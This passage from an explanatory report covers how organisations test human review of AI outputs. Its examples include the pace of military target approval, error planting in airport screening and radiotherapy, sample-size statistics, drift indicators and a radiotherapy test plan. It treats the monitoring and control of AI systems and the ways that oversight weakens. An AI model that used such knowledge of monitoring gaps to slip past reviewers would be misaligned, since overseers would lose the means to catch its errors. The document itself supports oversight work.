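| What the summary includes | Developer | Facts that the reviewer had no reason to look for |
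| Quota and override reports | Operations manager | Errors that reviewers had no time to find or correct |
| Decision on one file | Reviewer | Errors that she had the time, facts and power to correct |

More than one person may be responsible for the same harm. If a reviewer ignored a record of a hospital visit on her screen, she shares responsibility with the manager who gave her only a minute to read it.

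### Approving military targets

Military targeting is a hard case for human approval because a mistaken strike can kill people and can't be undone. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target, and it sets no minimum time for approval. Green notes a similar problem with "meaningful human control", a principle for such weapons that is widely supported but has no agreed meaning.

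According to a Straits Times column, a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in early 2026 was partly about the distinction between fully autonomous weapons and weapons under human control. The column argues that this distinction is too limited a measure of how much control people really have. Even when a person makes the final decision, AI can greatly increase the number of possible targets and cut the time between finding and attacking a target from hours to minutes or seconds.

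Suppose an officer works a ten-hour shift approving targets proposed by software. With 20 targets, the officer has 30 minutes for each, enough to compare recent images and ask an analyst who else uses the building. With 600 targets, the officer has one minute for each, enough to confirm that the file is complete and that the location isn't on a list of protected sites. An officer who clicks "approve" at that pace hasn't judged the target and is mostly relying on the software usually being right.

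The number of errors also grows with the pace. If 10% of the proposed targets are wrong, an officer who spends 30 minutes on each target sees two bad ones in a shift, and an officer who spends one minute on each sees 60. If the slower officer catches half of the bad targets and the faster one catches 5%, the slower officer lets one through and the faster one lets 57 through. These rates are invented, but a commander would need the real ones before claiming that human approval makes the strikes safe.

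A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so most of the human judgement has to come earlier, when a commander decides where, when and at what the defensive system may fire. A planned strike on a building usually allows more time, and the commander should be accountable for how much of it to use for review.

The Straits Times column warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than clearly having none. Here, a commander might accept a faster pace of strikes because they believe someone is checking each one. Spending 30 minutes on each of the 600 targets would take 30 officers. A commander with only one officer would have to limit the software to 20 targets a shift.

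## Testing the arrangement before and during use

The targeting example used invented catch rates, but an organisation can measure its own. It needs to test the workflow thoroughly before it goes live, then more lightly for as long as people use it. Most organisations would report overall accuracy, but that figure can stay the same or even improve while reviewers catch fewer of the errors that matter.

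### Four steps before launch

Before anyone sees results, the organisation should choose the outcome it cares about and decide how much weight to give each kind of error, so that nobody can pick weights that favour a system they have already bought. Suppose two arrangements each handle 10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous. One misses 10 dangerous cases and wrongly flags 290 harmless ones, while the other misses 50 and wrongly flags 250. Both are 97% accurate, but if a miss is 40 times as bad as a false alarm, their weighted error totals are 690 and 2,250. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, says organisations should write down the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for error.

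Next, the organisation measures the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. Reviewers may remember a case they have just judged, so different reviewers should see it with and without the AI, or the same reviewer should see it again some weeks later. Di Santi and Florida express the result as

gain = (score together − better score alone) / better score alone

In the earlier invented case, the gain is −1.6%, a loss that a comparison with the reviewer alone would have hidden.

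Detecting a small loss in accuracy takes many cases. That reviewer changed 54 correct AI answers to wrong ones and corrected 40 wrong ones. If a hospital saw those counts in a test of 1,000 cases, the net loss would be 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 3.3 points to a gain of about 0.5. The hospital would need about 3,800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-point loss.

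The third step is to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a new display raises the share of its correct answers that reviewers accept from 90% to 95%, but lowers the share of the AI's wrong answers that they correct from 60% to 30%. Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 88.5%, although reviewers now correct half as many of the AI's mistakes. An accurate AI makes few mistakes, so the organisation will usually have to add cases that the AI is known to get wrong, then weight them back to their normal share when it calculates overall accuracy. If reviewers record an answer before seeing the AI's, the test also gives the switching and holding rates.

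Finally, the organisation repeats the test after some weeks of use and after every software update. Practice can change the result, as it did for the DeepMind fact-checkers, who stopped benefiting from quoted evidence. Fatigue can also change it, sometimes within minutes. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of airport screeners with a high workload. Their detection of planted threats fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster. An average for the whole shift would hide this, so the test should record how long each reviewer had been working.

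### Planting errors in real work

In ordinary work, nobody knows what reviewers missed until it causes harm, and often nobody finds out even then. A planted error is a known mistake or danger that an organisation inserts into the work to see whether reviewers catch it.

Airports have tested screeners with simulated threats for decades. In Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), US officials described scanners that would show screeners fictional guns at random and record their responses. The technique, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it added the threat. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the added picture; otherwise, someone searches the bag.

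*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version the UK retained, sets rules for the technique. The system must not warn screeners that a planted threat is coming. It must tell them afterwards whether they caught or missed it, and keep each person's results for at least 12 months. Systems that show a stored image of a whole bag, instead of adding a threat to the image of a real bag, should not show a screener the same image twice in 12 months. The authority must monitor whether the images are realistic.

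**Choosing the errors.** Past accidents, near misses and the AI's known mistakes are good first sources of test errors. The set should include errors that the AI assistance fails to flag. Otherwise the test mostly measures whether reviewers follow flags, and a reviewer who follows every flag without thinking will score well.

Airports usually plant threats in 1% to 4% of bags. A lower rate takes longer to produce a useful estimate of how many errors reviewers catch, since 60 planted errors at 1% require 6,000 cases. A higher rate makes errors seem more common, and people find more of what they see often. An organisation that plants errors for only a month therefore measures its reviewers when they are probably more alert than usual, whereas if it plants errors permanently, the extra alertness is a benefit.

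A prescription planted as a test could reach a patient and cause harm, which a planted picture cannot. The system therefore has to block the planted item whatever the reviewer decides, as the system in Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands. Somebody other than the reviewers should also keep a list of the planted items and check each day that all of them have been removed.

### How artificial errors mislead

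Planted errors can look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate a sample of X-ray images with projected threats. The researchers found that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene. The figure was 8% for threats inside a bag and 65% for threats among loose items in a tray. Threats in less realistic images also tended to be easier to detect.

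The scores can still be useful. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose detection of planted threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

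But screeners caught a higher share of planted threats than of real items, of which they found 79%. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing one month with another than for estimating how many real dangers get through. Even comparisons over time are uncertain, because detection of planted threats rose over the four years and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the pictures. The airport had replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more, starting with the easiest, when average detection approaches 90%.

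Planting can also get screeners into the habit of wrongly assuming that a bag is safe when the system reports that it planted nothing in it. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests, which also test hand searches.

### Planted errors in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy has a similar problem, because a physicist may check many treatment plans before seeing one with a serious error. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) inserted 20 plans with simulated errors into meetings where doctors review each other's work. The doctors missed 45% of the errors, according to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*. Detection rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the next four, while more doctors learned of the study. As a safety precaution, most of the errors were placed in palliative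 plans, which may have lowered detection if doctors check such plans less rigorously.

A test should score what reviewers do as well as what they notice. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, five radiation therapists checked scans before software used them for planning. One pointed out every planted error aloud but was distracted by the surroundings and approved all the scans. That therapist gave the top rating for confidence in using the software, so a staff survey would not have revealed the problem.

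Counting only the errors caught can be just as misleading. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) gave five physicists 20 prostate radiotherapy plans made by an AI system. Five of the plans contained a deliberately wrong dose, a wrong margin (the safety border around the treated area) or both. The physicists caught about 80% of the dose errors and never questioned a correct dose, though the paper's text and table give different totals for the dose errors.

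Two of the five reviewers missed all four margin errors because they didn't check margins. The other three caught all four, but they also wrongly flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins. Measuring a margin by hand is difficult, and two programs can draw the same margin slightly differently. Labelling the non-standard margins in the plans did not help. Court and colleagues conclude that hospitals cannot rely on this review to catch wrong margins, and suggest automated checks and a warning when someone enters an unusual value.

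The study was small, and all five physicists came from one institution. A hospital can conclude very little from a reviewer catching four errors out of four, because a reviewer who misses half of all such errors would do that about one time in sixteen.

### How many planted errors are enough

If reviewers catch all 60 planted errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that they miss less than about 5% of errors. Reviewers who miss a share p of errors have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of catching all n planted errors. With 60 errors, that chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. The shortcut used earlier for an agent's record, three divided by the number of trials, also gives 5% (3/60).

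| Missed out of 60 | Observed miss rate | True miss rate probably below | Errors needed to stay below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 59 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 93 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% | 124 |

One miss raises the limit by more than half, and two misses double it. The last column shows how many planted errors the organisation would have needed to show a miss rate below 5% despite those misses. The organisation should choose the number in advance, because planting more errors until the result looks good makes the limit meaningless. Requiring a perfect score can also fail good reviewers, since a team with a true miss rate of only 2% has just a 30% chance of catching all 60 errors.

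The calculation treats each planted error as a separate, random draw from the errors that matter. Sixty versions of the same wrong dose would show only that reviewers can catch that wrong dose. The limit applies only to the team's average miss rate. If six people each see ten planted errors and catch them all, any one of them could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26%.

### Signs to watch in daily use

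Tests with planted errors produce data slowly, so an organisation may also want indicators it can measure in every case. Mitchell and colleagues propose several for AI agents, and other workflows can use them too.

Review time is the easiest measure to collect. One suggestion is to look for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work is more complex. But people also speed up as they learn, and a long review may mean that someone left the screen open and walked away.

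Requests for more evidence, a sign mentioned earlier, may stop simply because the designer has put that evidence on the main screen. Reviewers can also request evidence out of habit, opening every file without reading any of them.

High agreement between reviewers can be nearly meaningless when almost every case is fine. Two people who each approve 97% of cases at random will agree on about 94% of them (0.97² + 0.03²). Reviewers may also agree because both followed the AI, so some double checks should happen without it. Low agreement could mean that the reviewers were careless or that the cases are hard to judge.

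The ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it. A falling override rate doesn't show on its own whether human review is working. If a team's rate halves between January and June, the AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking its output.

| | January | June, if the AI improved | June, if attention fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's errors | 50 | 25 | 50 |
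| Errors corrected | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct answers overridden | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **Override rate** | **5%** | **2.5%** | **2.5%** |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 60 | 48 | 48 | 24 |

The override log looks the same in both versions of June, but the results for the planted errors differ. The team can also use these results to estimate how many mistakes the AI is making. If the team corrects 20 real errors and catches 80% of planted ones, the AI probably made about 20/0.8 = 25 mistakes. If it catches 40%, the AI probably made about 50. Somebody has to check which overrides were justified before doing this calculation. If the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones, the estimate will be too low. A fall in the catch rate would still be a warning, provided the planted errors had not become harder to catch.

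Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

### Surveillance and gaming

All of these measures record how individual people work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that the measures tend to stop working once people have a reason to aim for them (Goodhart's law). Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted threats.

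Scores from planted threats are often too imprecise to judge individual screeners. Buser and colleagues calculated the scores' reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences instead of chance. Experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups and at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for a person. In the first half-year of data, it took 93 planted threats per screener to reach 0.7 and 159 to reach 0.8. In the eighth half-year, it took 324 to reach 0.8, because most screeners were scoring near the maximum and the differences between them had shrunk. About 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that. A hospital that plants one or two errors a month per reviewer has no basis for ranking its reviewers.

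People can also raise their scores without becoming better reviewers, by flagging everything, warning colleagues about a planted case, or learning what planted cases look like. Flagging everything works at many airports, since the system Buser and colleagues studied could not measure false alarms. An organisation can discourage these tactics by counting false alarms, replacing its planted cases often and reporting only team results to managers. It should tell staff that it plants cases, though not when, and what it will do with the data. A person who misses a planted case should be told privately and given a break or more practice.

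Practice cases should be different from test cases. *Simulated error training for the physics plan and chart review* (2024), a report by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, describes simulated errors as a way to learn what rare mistakes look like. If the same cases appear in the test, a good score may only show that people remember them.

### A test plan for checking radiotherapy plans

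Suppose a group of hospitals uses AI to make its prostate radiotherapy plans. A second program, the checker, highlights any dose or margin that differs from the group's protocol. Some patients need a non-standard margin, so a physicist decides whether each difference is a mistake. The numbers below are illustrative, and the group would have to set its own.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Workload | 600 plans a month, eight physicists, no more than five plans each a day |
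| Outcome | Wrong doses and margins that get past the physicist |
| Costs | 50 for approving a wrong plan, 1 for returning a sound one |
| Test before launch | 240 old plans, 60 with a planted error. One physicist checks each plan unaided and another checks it with the checker, at random. The group also scores the checker alone |
| Reporting | Misses and false alarms, separately for plans where the checker was right and wrong |
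| Planted errors in use | 12 a month (2% of plans), half in doses and half in margins. The checker stays silent on half of them |
| Safeguard | Treatment machines reject planted plans by a code that physicists cannot see. A colleague removes them daily |
| Monthly signs | Review time, overrides, requests for earlier scans, and agreement on 30 plans that two physicists check |
| Repeat of the full test | After six weeks, after six months and after each software update |
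| Authority | The head of physics can stop the workflow without asking anyone |

The group launches the checker only if physicists using it miss no more than two of the 60 planted errors and return no more than 18 of the 180 sound plans. Their total cost must also be lower than that of either the physicists or the checker working alone. A team with a true miss rate of 2% has an 88% chance of meeting the limit on misses, and a team with a rate of 10% has about a 5% chance. Physicists will probably do better in the test than at work because a quarter of the test plans contain errors, so the group has to keep planting errors after launch.

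| Result in use | Response |
|---|---|
| 0–2 of the latest 60 planted errors missed | Continue |
| 3–6 missed, mostly where the checker was silent | Redesign: physicists record the dose and margin they expect before seeing the checker's marks |
| 3–6 missed, mostly on days when physicists exceeded five plans | Hire more physicists or accept fewer plans |
| 3–6 missed, with no clear pattern | Repeat the full test within a month |
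| 7 or more of the latest 60 missed, or 4 of one month's 12 | Withdraw the AI planning system |
| More than 10% of sound plans returned in a month | Redesign the margin check |
| A seriously wrong plan reaches a patient | Suspend the workflow until the group knows why |

The limit of seven misses comes from the group's decision that it can tolerate a miss rate of 5%. Physicists who miss 5% of planted errors would miss seven or more out of 60 only about 3% of the time, so seven misses are good evidence that their miss rate is higher. The group needs five months to plant 60 errors, which is too long to wait if the physicists' attention drops sharply, so it also set a limit of four misses in one month. At a 5% miss rate, four or more misses would occur by chance in about one month in 450.

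If the group withdraws the AI, staff will have to make 600 plans a month by hand. The ICO suggests having a manual fallback ready and agreeing in advance how long it will run while developers fix the problem. The group should rehearse the switch before launch and have its staff make some plans by hand every month so they don't forget how.
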